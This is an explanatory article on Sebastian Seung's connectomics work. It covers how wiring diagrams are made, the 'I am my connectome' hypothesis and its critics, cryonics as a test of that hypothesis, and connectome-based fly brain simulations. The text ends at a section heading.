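# Sebastian Seung on connectomes, mind uploading and brain-based minds

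## Who is Sebastian Seung, and how is a connectome made?

H. Sebastian Seung is a neuroscientist and computer scientist at Princeton University who helped make the first wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. Outside his field, people know him mainly for a 2010 TED talk, "I am my connectome", and a 2012 book, *Connectome*, in which he argues that a person's memories and character lie in the connections among brain cells. According to news reports in December 2025, he founded Memazing, a company that aims to build digital brains from animal brain maps.

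Neurons are nerve cells that receive signals from other cells and send their own. Most look something like trees, with long, thin branches. A synapse is the contact point where one neuron signals to another. A connectome, or wiring diagram, is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Connectomics is the science of making and reading such maps.

### From theory to image analysis

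Seung received his doctorate from Harvard in 1990, according to his Princeton University faculty profile, *Sebastian Seung*. His subject was theoretical physics, but a summer at Bell Laboratories in 1989 had already drawn him to the theory of neural networks, particularly the question of how a network of neurons could arrive at sudden understanding. He built mathematical models of such networks at Bell Labs and then at MIT, where he won tenure a year early.

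Nobody could check the models. He told the New York Times Magazine's *Sebastian Seung’s Quest to Map the Human Brain* (2015) that decades might pass without anyone learning whether any of the theories was correct. In November 2005 his old Bell Labs mentor David Tank suggested a way out. Winfried Denk, a physicist in Heidelberg, had built a device that imaged brain tissue finely enough to show the connections between individual neurons, but people still had to follow each neuron through thousands of pictures by eye. The field needed software to do it. Seung took two graduate students to Heidelberg in January 2006 and gave up theory for work that, in his words, some theorists regarded as "too blue-collar". The Howard Hughes Medical Institute stopped funding his laboratory in 2010, and he moved to Princeton in 2014.

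He has also worked in industry. In June 2018, Samsung announced that he was joining Samsung Research, its research arm (Samsung, 2018), and in June 2020 he became its head (Kim, *Samsung Electronics Appoints AI Expert Sebastian Seung as Head of 'Samsung Research'*). In a December 2022 reshuffle, Samsung moved him to a president's post for outside research partnerships and recruitment (Moon, *New Samsung Strengthens Synergy of '6G·AI'... Leading Communications and Driving AI*). He was still a president there in September 2023, when he was quoted advising staff on generative AI (Kim, 2023, *Samsung urged to secure lead in AI revolution*). When the US National Academy of Sciences elected him in April 2026, *Sebastian Seung elected to the National Academy of Sciences* (Fuller-Wright, 2026) listed Samsung beside Bell Labs as a place where he had worked, so he had probably left Samsung by then.

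### From tissue to wiring diagram

To make a connectome, technicians take a dead brain, fix the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes stand out, and set it in a resin hard enough to cut. They then cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope, because the finest branches of a neuron are too thin for an ordinary light microscope to separate. In the images of the fly brain that Seung's group mapped, each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) measured 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres, according to the Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*. At that resolution, a cubic millimetre of tissue contains about 1.6 quadrillion voxels.

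Another method needs no slices. A microscope photographs the face of a block of tissue, a beam of ions removes a layer a few nanometres deep, and the microscope photographs the fresh face underneath. Janelia, the Howard Hughes institute's research campus near Washington, favours this method. It gives equally fine detail in all three directions, but the machines are easily disturbed. One Janelia scientist lost a run of several months, days from the end, when a heat wave disrupted the air conditioning.

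Programs then align the images, shifting and warping each one until it lines up with its neighbours. This is necessary because slices stretch and wrinkle, and software loses track of a branch that jumps sideways from one image to the next.

Seung spent most of his career after 2006 on segmentation, the division of the images into separate neurons. His laboratory first applied convolutional networks to it in 2007. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image and learns from examples what the filters should detect. Here the examples are pieces of tissue that people have traced by hand. The trained network estimates whether neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell, and other software joins the voxels into solid shapes. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes Google's variant, the flood-filling network, which starts from a single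 pixel and spreads outward to the rest of the same object.

The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two neurons into one. People correct these errors with software's help, a step called proofreading, which now takes most of the human labour. For FlyWire, the project that mapped the fly brain, Seung's group and its partners put the segmentation online in a shared editing system. Fly laboratories around the world corrected the neurons that interested them, and central teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. To check the result, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, had 826 finished neurons proofread again. The two versions had a match score of 99.2% by volume, on a measure that penalises both missing and surplus material.

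Finally, software detects each synapse as a pair of points, one on the sending neuron and one on the receiving neuron, and assigns both points to neurons in the segmentation. This is the weakest part of the map. Dorkenwald and colleagues detected about 130 million synapses in the fly's brain, but only 54.5 million of them run between two proofread neurons. While 93.7% of the sending ends are assigned to proofread neurons, only 44.7% of the receiving ends are, because these are mostly on tiny branches, many of which nobody has yet reattached to their neurons.

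The "complete" fly connectome has nearly every neuron but fewer than half of the detected synapses. Losing synapses at random rarely hides a strong connection, because fly neurons usually connect through several at once. Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, which gives about 2.7 million connections in the brain. The connectome omits all electrical synapses, where current passes directly from cell to cell, because the images are too coarse to show them.

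### The shrinking human share

People made the first connectome almost entirely by hand. In 1970 a group under the biologist Sydney Brenner began slicing *C. elegans*, a transparent worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. They traced each neuron with pens through thousands of photographs, and that step alone took more than a dozen years. The map appeared in 1986. When Seung entered the field, he estimated that one person using the same approach would need about a million years to trace a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and about a trillion years to trace a whole human brain.

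His first solution was to recruit the public. EyeWire, an online game his laboratory launched in 2012, gave players small cubes of a mouse's retina in which software had begun colouring a neuron's branches, and awarded points for colouring in the rest. By early 2015 it had 165,000 players, including a Bulgarian schoolboy who once played for almost 24 hours. By March 2025 about 350,000 people had played, and together they had traced about 6,000 neurons.

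The players' tracings also served as training data. Princeton University's *Mapping an entire (fly) brain* explains that models trained on them became good enough for software to draw the neurons in FlyWire, leaving people to check them. The project reconstructed 139,255 neurons from 21 million images and published the result in October 2024. The human work took 33 person-years. Seung estimated that it would have taken almost 50,000 without AI, about 1,500 times as much.

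The next large map, of a male fly's central nervous system, gives little sign that the human share of the work has kept falling. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports 166,691 neurons and an estimated 44 person-years of proofreading. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron, compared with 28 for FlyWire. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different microscopes and software, and the male map covers more than the brain.

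### Where mapping stands

The male map has the most neurons of any connectome to date, and about 125 million synaptic connections. Janelia, Google and their collaborators published it in *Cell* in September 2026. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eye or antenna through the brain to the leg muscles. They can also compare the male brain with FlyWire's female one.

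No one has mapped a whole mammal's brain. The largest piece so far is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which a consortium co-led by Seung published in April 2025 after nine years' work. The researchers first recorded activity in the living tissue while the mouse ran on a treadmill and watched film clips. Then they cut the tissue into roughly 28,000 slices, and Seung's team segmented the images. Proofreaders had finished a major portion of the map by publication, but not all of it. According to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see*, Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote in 1979 that it was useless to ask for the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue together with the firing of its neurons.

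Seung's laboratory has stopped doing image analysis and handed that work to Zetta AI, a company launched by his former student Thomas Macrina, which aligns and segments images and proofreads the results for other research groups. The laboratory now concentrates on interpreting the maps, though it is also part of a US government-funded project to scale the technology up to a whole mouse brain.

### Forty years to a human brain?

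The Seung Lab's rule of thumb is that a mouse brain is 1,000 times larger than a fly's, and a human brain is 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, so a human brain is a million times larger than a fly's. Neuron counts roughly agree, since a human brain has 86 billion neurons and a fly's has 139,255, a ratio of about 620,000. The gap is wider by volume. According to Princeton's account of the mouse map, the mapped cubic millimetre is equivalent to about 20 fly brains and is a thousandth of a mouse brain, which would make one mouse brain equal to 20,000 fly brains.

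In 2012 Seung said in Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome* that one could calculate the time needed to map a whole human brain by extrapolating Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, and that the answer was "say, 40 years". He did not show the calculation. To illustrate with figures that are not Seung's, closing a millionfold gap takes about 20 doublings, or 40 years at two years each. The answer depends a good deal on the starting point. No fly connectome existed in 2012, and counting up from the worm's 302 neurons takes 28 doublings, or 56 years.

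On one reading, progress since then has beaten the forecast. Between 2012 and 2024 the largest complete connectome grew from 302 neurons to 139,255, which is nearly nine doublings in twelve years, or one every 16 months. Gerry Rubin, then Janelia's director, had said around 2014 that if the field could not map the fly within ten years there was "no prayer" for it, and FlyWire just met that deadline. But the growth rate comes from only two data points, which are weak evidence of a trend. The worm's record had stood for 26 years when Seung spoke, and the male fly map raised FlyWire's record by only a fifth.

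A bigger worry is that Seung's estimate of 40 years applies only if computation is what limits progress, and much of the delay now lies elsewhere. Berg and colleagues needed seven microscopes for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres. If a mouse brain is about a thousand cubic millimetres, as Princeton's fraction implies, the same seven machines would need about 13,000 years. (The mouse projects use other, faster microscopes for this reason.) Human proofreaders also have to check the neurons, and faster chips don't speed up their work. At FlyWire's rate, proofreading a thousand fly brains would take 33,000 person-years, and a million would take 33 million.

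Better AI might reduce the proofreading that people have to do by hand. Google's team reports that adding synthetic neurons to its training data made its segmentation faster and more accurate. Sven Dorkenwald, who led the FlyWire work as Seung's student, plans to train software to imitate human proofreaders, using the millions of corrections they have already made. In the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2026), he calls proofreading a bottleneck and says people cannot proofread a whole mouse brain by hand. He thinks a complete mouse connectome is achievable in 10 to 15 years.

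If he is right, the mouse connectome will be finished between about 2035 and 2040. Going from mouse to human is another thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, which would take 20 more years at the pace of Moore's law. That would put a human connectome between about 2055 and 2060, not long after the 2052 date that Seung's remark implied. Seung would be about 86 in 2052. When the New York Times Magazine asked whether he would live to see it, he said it was possible, "if we assume that I exercise and eat right". Januszewski and Jain, whose team segmented the male fly, say the human brain is still out of reach and give no date.

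## Is a person their connectome?

Seung wants to map a whole human brain because he thinks the map might record who the person was. During his TED talk, he had the audience chant the talk's title, "I am my connectome". He then admitted that nobody knew whether this was correct and said he only wanted them to remember it, according to the transcript on VoiceTube. In *Q&A with Sebastian Seung*, he explained to Szalavitz that the line is shorthand for the connectome hypothesis, the idea that the pattern of connections between a person's neurons somehow encodes all of that person's characteristics.

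The claim that a person is their connectome is stronger than "you are your brain". Kriegeskorte (2012), a neuroscientist who reviewed Seung's book for Times Higher Education, pointed out that a brain contains much besides wiring, including the processes inside each neuron and the chemicals that drift outside the synapses. Seung proposes that personality and consciousness may not depend on these.

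Seung doesn't set out the case for the hypothesis as a formal argument in *Connectome* (2012), but it comes to roughly this:

1. Memories and character persist while neural activity comes and goes.
2. So something more stable than activity must hold them.
3. Learning changes the connections between neurons, and connections can last.
4. Therefore the connections hold memories and character.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth doesn't strictly follow from the third. If learning changes connections, then connections are a good candidate for where memories are stored, but learning might also change other lasting parts of the brain.

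### The river and the riverbed

Many neuroscientists told Seung that a dead brain could not reveal much about a mind, because a person is the activity of their neurons. He answers that "self" covers two things. One changes from moment to moment, as a person gets angry, cheers up or thinks about the housework. The other, which includes childhood memories and temperament, lasts for decades and persists during sleep. He compares the first to a river and the second to the riverbed, which directs the water but is reshaped by it over the years.

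He gave Scientific American a more everyday example, the old joke "I quit smoking every day". Putting down a cigarette takes only a change in neural activity, but staying off cigarettes for life probably takes a change in the connectome.

Seung lists four ways a connectome can change, which he calls the four Rs. In reweighting, an existing synapse becomes stronger or weaker. Stronger synapses are generally bigger, with more transmitter on the sending side and more receptors on the receiving side. In reconnection, neurons create new synapses or eliminate old ones. In rewiring, neurons grow and retract whole branches. In regeneration, new neurons are born and existing ones are lost.

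The evidence for reweighting is the most direct. When experimenters put an electrode into each of two connected neurons and make them fire repeatedly, either together or one after the other, the synapse between them gets stronger. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule of this kind in 1949. This strengthening lasts as long as the punctured neurons stay alive, which is a few hours at most, though cruder experiments on large groups of neurons suggest it can last for weeks. As evidence for reconnection, researchers have watched the same branch of a neuron in a living mouse's cortex for two weeks and seen some of its spines (the tiny protrusions that carry most synapses between excitatory neurons) appear and others vanish.

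In 2012 Seung found little evidence either way on whether rewiring and regeneration store memories. In *Rewiring the connectome*, Bennett, Kirby and Finnerty (2018) reported new evidence that learning rewires local circuits. They define rewiring as a change in the connectivity between neurons, which seems broad enough to include what Seung calls reconnection.

Seung uses the example of a first kiss to explain how changed connections could amount to a memory. The kiss happens under a magnolia, outside a red brick house, with a plane overhead. Suppose different neurons stand for each of these things. They all fire during the kiss, so the synapses among them strengthen, and they become what Hebb called a cell assembly. Years later, the smell of magnolia activates one part of the assembly, activity spreads through the strong synapses, and the person remembers the rest of the scene. If the neurons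 fire in a fixed order instead, the strengthened synapses run in one direction and form a synaptic chain, which can replay a sequence.

Seung himself raises an obvious difficulty with the theory. Only a tiny fraction of the possible connections in a brain exist, so the synapse that a new memory needs may not be there to strengthen. He suggests that neurons keep making synapses at random, and that the brain strengthens the useful ones and discards the others. He calls this speculative, and says the whole chapter on memory leans "uncomfortably" towards speculation.

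Seung also told Szalavitz that nobody knows whether a memory that lasts 20 years involves any synapses that have lasted as long, though that is the natural guess. An overall pattern might survive while its individual connections form and disappear. That would complicate the third step of the argument but not refute it, since a map made on any given day would still contain the pattern.

Experience keeps altering the connectome, so the slogan also can't mean that a person is one fixed wiring diagram. Seung imagines a "connectome twin" whose brain starts out wired exactly like his. After the two have spent a week together, a gang of kidnappers plans to shoot one of them. By Seung's own account, a week of experience changes a connectome, so the twins are no longer wired identically. It may therefore matter which one is shot, although at first it seems not to, since his memories and personality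 would survive in the other.

### What survives the cold

To support the first two steps, Seung points to people who have come back from near death. In May 1999 Anna Bagenholm, a young doctor, was skiing in Norway near the Arctic Circle when she fell headfirst through the ice on a stream. By the time a rescue team cut her free, she had been under for more than an hour, her heart had stopped, and her temperature was 57°F (about 14°C). Doctors warmed her slowly until her heart started again, and after a month in intensive care she recovered well enough to return to work and skiing, according to the New York Times Magazine.

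No one could record her brain activity under the ice, so her case can't prove that all of it stopped. Surgery provides better evidence. For some very risky operations, surgeons stop the heart and cool the whole body below 18 degrees Celsius, which effectively shuts down the brain. Seung reports that patients usually survive with their memories intact. The forum post *why do i believe preserving structure is enough* adds that very deep anaesthesia can flatten the brain's electrical activity without cooling, and that trials on healthy volunteers found no evidence of cognitive impairment afterwards.

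Long-term memory, then, does not need uninterrupted activity. But Bagenholm's case doesn't show whether it needs the wiring, because cold preserves nearly everything in the brain by slowing chemical reactions of all kinds. Her brain also kept its receptor proteins, the ion channels that govern how each neuron fires, the chemical marks on its DNA, and the astrocytes and other cells that surround neurons. If part of her memory had been stored in any of these, she would have recovered just the same. To separate the role of the wiring from that of the molecules, we would need a case in which only one of them survived.

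Most neuroscientists still think the brain's wiring is probably where long-term memories are stored. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence was still missing 70 years after Hebb. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them experts on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and the rest from neuroscience at large. Of the whole sample, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are maintained primarily by the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses.

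That is a solid majority for something close to Seung's view of memory. But "primarily" allows for other contributors, and the respondents reached no clear consensus on which features of the brain, or which scale of detail, are critical. The statement also covered only memory, while Seung's hypothesis includes personality and intellect, for which the evidence so far is much less direct.

### Same wiring, different behaviour

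Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, studies the circuits of about 30 neurons that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. She has shown that neuromodulators, chemical signals that wash over a whole circuit, can fundamentally change what it does without changing its wiring. A connectome doesn't include neuromodulators. Marder told the New York Times Magazine that for anyone who wants to understand the brain, "the connectome is absolutely necessary and completely insufficient." If 30 neurons in a lobster can do several jobs with the same wiring, a wiring diagram of a human brain may leave a great deal undetermined.

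Seung agrees with her. "Necessary," he replied, "is still a pretty strong word, right?"

This is a good defence of making connectomes, but it does little to defend the slogan "You are your connectome", which implies, contrary to Marder, that the connectome is enough.

A better reply is that neuromodulator levels rise and fall, so they may belong with the river rather than the riverbed. Seung writes in his book that neurons in the brainstem release neuromodulators that wake the cortex, and that a person can't be conscious without them. Yet people don't lose their memories each time they fall asleep. A neuromodulator can determine what a circuit does at the moment without storing anything the person has learned.

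The reply works better for memory than for character. Suppose one person is more anxious than another partly because their brain has always released more of some neuromodulator, or responded to it more strongly. That difference would be a lasting part of who they are, but a wiring diagram might miss it.

Seung concedes more in the book than he did with the magazine. Neurotransmitter can leak out of one synapse and reach neurons that have no synapse there. He accepts that the hypothesis may have to be rejected if such signals prove critical to how the brain works. The fallback would be "you are your brain", which is easier to defend but much less useful, because nobody can list everything in a brain that would have to be recorded.

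Kriegeskorte also worried that two neurons with identical connections could respond differently if their ion channels differ. Seung argues that neurons come in types, and that neurons of one type behave in much the same way in all normal brains. He therefore amends his slogan to "You are your connectome plus models of neuron types". Since everyone shares the same types, whatever is unique to one person would still be in the connectome.

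He concedes that this fails for the worm *C. elegans*, whose 300 or so neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons needs its own model. He says the slogan would be a "terrible approximation" for the worm. The same reasoning might weaken Marder's example, because the workings of each neuron also matter a lot in a stomach circuit of only 30. But it would not show that large brains avoid the problem.

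The amendment depends on neurons of one type being nearly interchangeable. If learning also adjusted the ion channels of particular neurons, a connectome would miss some personal information. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist and committed advocate of brain preservation, argues in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (2018) that this would do limited harm, because large networks tolerate noise and competition among their neurons tends to cancel small individual differences. Yet in his imagined scenario of someone being revived in 2098, machines measure a few key types of ion channel as well as the wiring, because some memories have turned out to be hard to read without the ion channel data.

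### Reading a memory

Seung compares neuroscientists to a farsighted alien who suspects that a man's notebook helps him remember things. The alien can hide the notebook and see whether the man gets confused, which is roughly what researchers do when they damage part of an animal's brain. Reading the notebook would settle the question, but the alien can't see the writing. Seung hopes connectomics will let neuroscientists read the brain's equivalent of that writing.

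He proposed starting with the zebra finch. A young male learns his father's song through tens of thousands of attempts, then sings it essentially the same way for life. The song repeats a motif that lasts between half a second and a second. In a brain region called HVC, each neuron that drives the song fires for a few milliseconds at its own fixed moment in the motif and is otherwise silent. A synaptic chain would produce this pattern of firing.

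One team would record when each HVC neuron fires as the bird sings, and keep the results secret. Another team would map the connectome of the same HVC, which is less than a cubic millimetre in volume. Any chain would be scrambled in the raw map, so a computer would look for an ordering of the neurons in which each connects mainly to those just after it. If it found one, the second team would predict the firing order from the wiring alone and compare the prediction with the recording. If every ordering left many connections running backwards or skipping far ahead, the chain theory would be wrong.

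The result could also help to distinguish between two of the four Rs. If birds learn purely by reweighting, the chain should show up only when the map includes the strengths of synapses, which researchers would estimate from their size. If birds also eliminate the synapses they don't need, a list of which neurons connect might be enough to reveal the chain.

If the team succeeded, it would know the order in which the neurons fire but not what the song sounds like. Seung calls this an "ungrounded" memory. To learn its content, researchers would have to record what the neurons respond to in the living animal, or trace the wiring all the way to the senses or the muscles and work out each neuron's role from that.

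The book also names a harder target, CA3, a part of the hippocampus where neurons connect to one another and might form cell assemblies. In 2015 Seung told the New York Times Magazine that he planned to find a specific memory in a mouse's brain and show how connections sustain it. He was setting up experiments with David Tank and the Nobel laureate Richard Axel.

Ten years later the challenge was still open. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group Hayworth runs, offers $100,000 to anyone who can decode a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections. In 2025 the group held a panel, which the podcast Brain Inspired released as *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025). The five panellists guessed that someone would decode such a memory within about two to five years, while the host guessed 30 or more.

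Much of that disagreement is about the word "non-trivial". Researchers can already work out from the connections of certain visual neurons, to some extent, what those neurons respond to, but few people would count a neuron's preference for a moving bar as a non-trivial memory. Some panellists wanted a score in bits of information. One proposed teaching each of 10 or 20 mice a different route through a series of obstacles and predicting from each brain which route the mouse had learned. Another would start by predicting whether a mouse had learned to turn left or right in a maze, which is a single bit. The most ambitious proposal for the songbird was a program that would turn microscope images of the entire song pathway into an audio file of the song.

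The panel was less sure of the theory than of the timetable. One panellist called the songbird among the easiest places to look, but guessed that HVC would not contain a chain. Another, asked how synapses encode a path that a mouse has learned, said that there were many models and that nobody knew exactly which connections to examine. The panel also discussed whether recording the living brain first would be cheating. One answer was that flies may not need such recordings, because so many of their neurons are close to the senses, but that it is hard to see how wiring alone could reveal what a neuron deep inside a mammal's brain represents.

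If that is right, a mammal's memory could be stored entirely in its connectome and still be impossible to read from the connectome alone. A failed attempt to read it would therefore count against the hypothesis only if the researchers knew where to look and how to interpret what they found. A success would be much easier to interpret, which is a good reason to start with the finch.

### A test for cryonics

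Cryonics is the practice of storing dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology will revive them. When Seung wrote his book, the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona charged $200,000 to store a body, or $80,000 to store only a head, in liquid nitrogen at minus 196 degrees Celsius. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* points out that no complex organism has ever gone through the full procedure and come back to life.

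In his penultimate chapter, Seung asks what would have to be true for this to work. The law defines death as an irreversible loss of function, but what counts as irreversible changes with technology. He argues that if the connectome hypothesis is correct, death can be defined as the destruction of the connectome, and this definition won't go out of date. He conjectures that a person whose connectome is gone has lost their memories for good, whatever medicine can do for the body. He does not claim the converse, since some of the information in a memory might be lost even if the connectome were perfectly preserved.

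This means that cryonics can be tested today, and could fail. Alcor vitrifies its members' brains, cooling them into a glassy solid without ice crystals, but by then the brains have usually gone without oxygen for hours. Seung proposed trying to map the connectome of a vitrified brain, perhaps from one of the dogs or cats that Alcor had preserved for its members. Synapses still look intact in published images of brain tissue a few hours after death, but he was less sure about the neurons' branches. Software or a person can bridge a single break by matching the two loose ends, but where many neighbouring branches have broken, there may be no way to tell which ends were once joined. With enough such damage, resurrecting the mind would almost certainly be impossible.

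Seung wrote that cryonics was "closer to religion than to science" because its members relied on faith in limitless technological progress, but some readers still took the chapter as an endorsement. One 2012 forum post was titled *New book from leading neuroscientist in support of cryonics and mind uploading*, though a commenter called the book's treatment of cryonics "horrendous". Asked by email for Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release* whether he thought such technologies would ever arrive, Seung declined to answer, saying his opinion was no more likely to be correct than anyone else's. He sat on an advisory board of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offers a prize for preserving a brain's structure, and spoke at an Alcor conference in October 2012. This involvement is consistent with wanting the test done, but it does not show that he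 expected cryonics to pass.

A cryonics advocate's review, Biostasis' *Connectome* (2012), objects to the comparison with religion, arguing that if acting without conclusive evidence is religious, so is choosing an experimental cancer drug. The review also argues that preservation needn't be perfect if someone can later infer the original wiring, perhaps with help from the person's genome, and that nobody knows the limits of such inference. Seung's standard already allows for some repair, but this argument does weaken a negative result, because wiring that today's software can't trace might still be recoverable unless the damage has left nothing to infer it from.

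Hayworth wants to replace cryonics with a method that is easier to check. Surgeons would pump glutaraldehyde, a chemical fixative, through a terminal patient's blood vessels. The fixative kills the patient almost at once and bonds the brain's proteins into a mesh that holds its fine structure in place. The surgeons would then add antifreeze and cool the body to minus 130 degrees. Researchers have done this with the brains of rabbits and pigs. Hayworth examined a rabbit brain under an electron microscope and said in Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* that it was "easy to trace the synaptic connections between the neurons".

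That passes Seung's criterion, at least for the tissue he examined. The result doesn't carry over to people who have been dead for hours because, as Biostasis warns, a fixative that arrives late can't reach all of the brain. Fixation also rules out any return to biological life. Hayworth accepts this and puts his hope in scanning the brain and running it as software. If the connectome hypothesis turns out to be incomplete, his method has the advantage that glutaraldehyde also holds most proteins in place, so a patient whose memories lay partly in the molecules would not depend on the wiring alone.

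## Could a mapped brain be run on a computer?

If the connectome hypothesis is right, a map of a dead person's brain might contain everything that made them who they were. But the map is static, so to produce a mind from it, a computer would have to calculate how activity travels through the wiring from one moment to the next. A whole-brain emulation is a computer copy of a brain that reproduces its causal workings closely enough to behave as the original would. Mind uploading is the whole-brain emulation of a particular person, meant to continue that person's mind. Seung devotes the last chapter of *Connectome* to it.

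### What Seung said in 2012

The chapter opens with humanity's changing ideas of heaven. The latest is that "Heaven is a really powerful computer", a line one reader quoted in the forum thread *New book from leading neuroscientist in support of cryonics and mind uploading*. Hand, reviewing the book in *Human Circuit Board*, found it hard to tell how seriously Seung took such dreams. Scientific American's reviewer wondered why the chapter didn't end with "a blanket condemnation", since its arguments seemed to justify one.

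According to Seung, an upload would need the brain's connections, their strengths, and a model of how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. If signals outside the synapses also matter, uploading might require simulating every atom in the brain. He wrote that the computing power for this was "completely out of the question" unless one's remote descendants survive for "galactic time scales". Whether uploading is feasible therefore depends heavily on the connectome hypothesis. Kriegeskorte likewise concluded that if the connectome is the right level of description, slicing and scanning a brain may be the way to save it from death, and perhaps the only way.

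Seung was cautious in his predictions. He told Cook (2012), in *Reverse Engineering the Human Brain*, that speculating about when anyone would map a whole human brain was "just for fun". When the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast immortality within a few decades, Seung replied in the book that "you, dear readers, will die, and so will I". On whether a mapped human brain could be simulated, he told Scientific American, "I don't know if that will be possible."

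In the same interview he said that simulation was "a lot harder than people think" and that its enthusiasts were more obsessed with science fiction than science. He compared it to genetics, where having a genome has not enabled anyone to simulate a cell. He then qualified this, saying that a connectome arguably gets you closer to a simulated brain than a genome does to a simulated cell, because current theories of perception and memory are fairly simple, though they may be wrong.

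Seung said less about whether an upload would be the same person. When Szalavitz asked whether a downloaded self would really be us or would just think it was, he talked about how hard it is to regenerate a brain. Taken literally, "You are your connectome" implies that a faithful running copy would be you, but he didn't draw that conclusion.

Nobody could test much of this in 2012. FlyWire made a better test possible.

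### A fly brain in three equations

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a computer model of neural activity whose connections come from a connectome. They took 127,400 proofread neurons from FlyWire and counted the synapses between each pair. Software had already predicted from the images which chemical transmitter each neuron releases. They treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate, according to these predictions, as inhibitory (making their targets less likely to fire) and all others as excitatory.

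Every neuron in the model follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rules. It adds up its inputs, leaks back towards a resting voltage, and fires if it reaches a threshold:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When an upstream neuron fires: g → g ± 0.275 mV × number of synapses

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input the neuron is receiving. The sign is plus for an excitatory upstream neuron and minus for an inhibitory one. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 mV, then returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Its signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron.

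Suppose several excitatory neurons, which together make 200 synapses onto one resting neuron, all fire at once. The resting neuron's input, g, jumps to 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV. In each one-millisecond step, g falls by a fifth, and the neuron's voltage rises by a twentieth of the difference between g and the voltage's height above rest.

| Time (ms) | Input g (mV) | Voltage v (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.00 |
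| 1 | 44.0 | −49.25 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.19 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.67 |
| 4 | 22.5 | −44.58 (fires) |

If an inhibitory neuron with 100 synapses onto the same cell had fired at the same moment, g would have started at 27.5 mV. The voltage would have risen by less than 5 mV and then fallen again, and the cell would not have fired.

Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 mV figure, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. All the other numbers came from the map or from earlier work on flies.

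### What the 91% measures

Sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one out of 100 when Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The comparison slightly favours the real wiring because they had tuned the model using it, but the gap is very large.

The model also predicted things that nobody knew. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracts flies to low salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. When the researchers used light to activate the neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend their proboscis to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model predicted that one set of touch neurons would barely activate a neuron on which they have 78 synapses,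 and recordings confirmed this.

Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check agreed with experiment. Of these, 106 came from a screen in which the researchers activated one cell type at a time and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%, but only 14 of the cell types caused any movement, so always predicting no movement would have scored 87%. Shiu and colleagues report 84% accuracy for the predictions outside the screen. This is still impressive for a model with one tuned number, but the predictions concern neurons and simple movements in feeding and grooming, not the general behaviour of a fly.

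### Learning the missing numbers

Another model from 2024 learns the properties of its neurons through training instead of assuming that all neurons are alike. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each cell type responds. The team set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from a real fly.

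They then compared the trained models with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Together the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and identified the cells known to detect the direction of motion. The models did poorly on direction when they had the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers. They also did poorly when they were trained with only a coarse wiring diagram.

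The 50 trained models had identical wiring, but they did not all work in the same way. The T4c cell type detects upward motion in real flies. In some models it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in others it had no preference. The upward group performed best at the training task, but its average error was less than half a percent lower than the downward group's.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, published the same day as Shiu's model, Seung (2024) used a different method to infer function from wiring. He argued that six cell types in the fly's visual system help it see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. This work is much closer to what he said in 2012, when he expected to learn a lot from connectomes whether or not anyone could simulate a brain.

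Much of the new work since 2024 has been on the body. FlyWire's map stops at the neck, and Rachel Wilson of Harvard compared such maps to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. A map that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, three months before the male fly map. A company gave Shiu's model a virtual body with no nerve cord before either map appeared in a journal.

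### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

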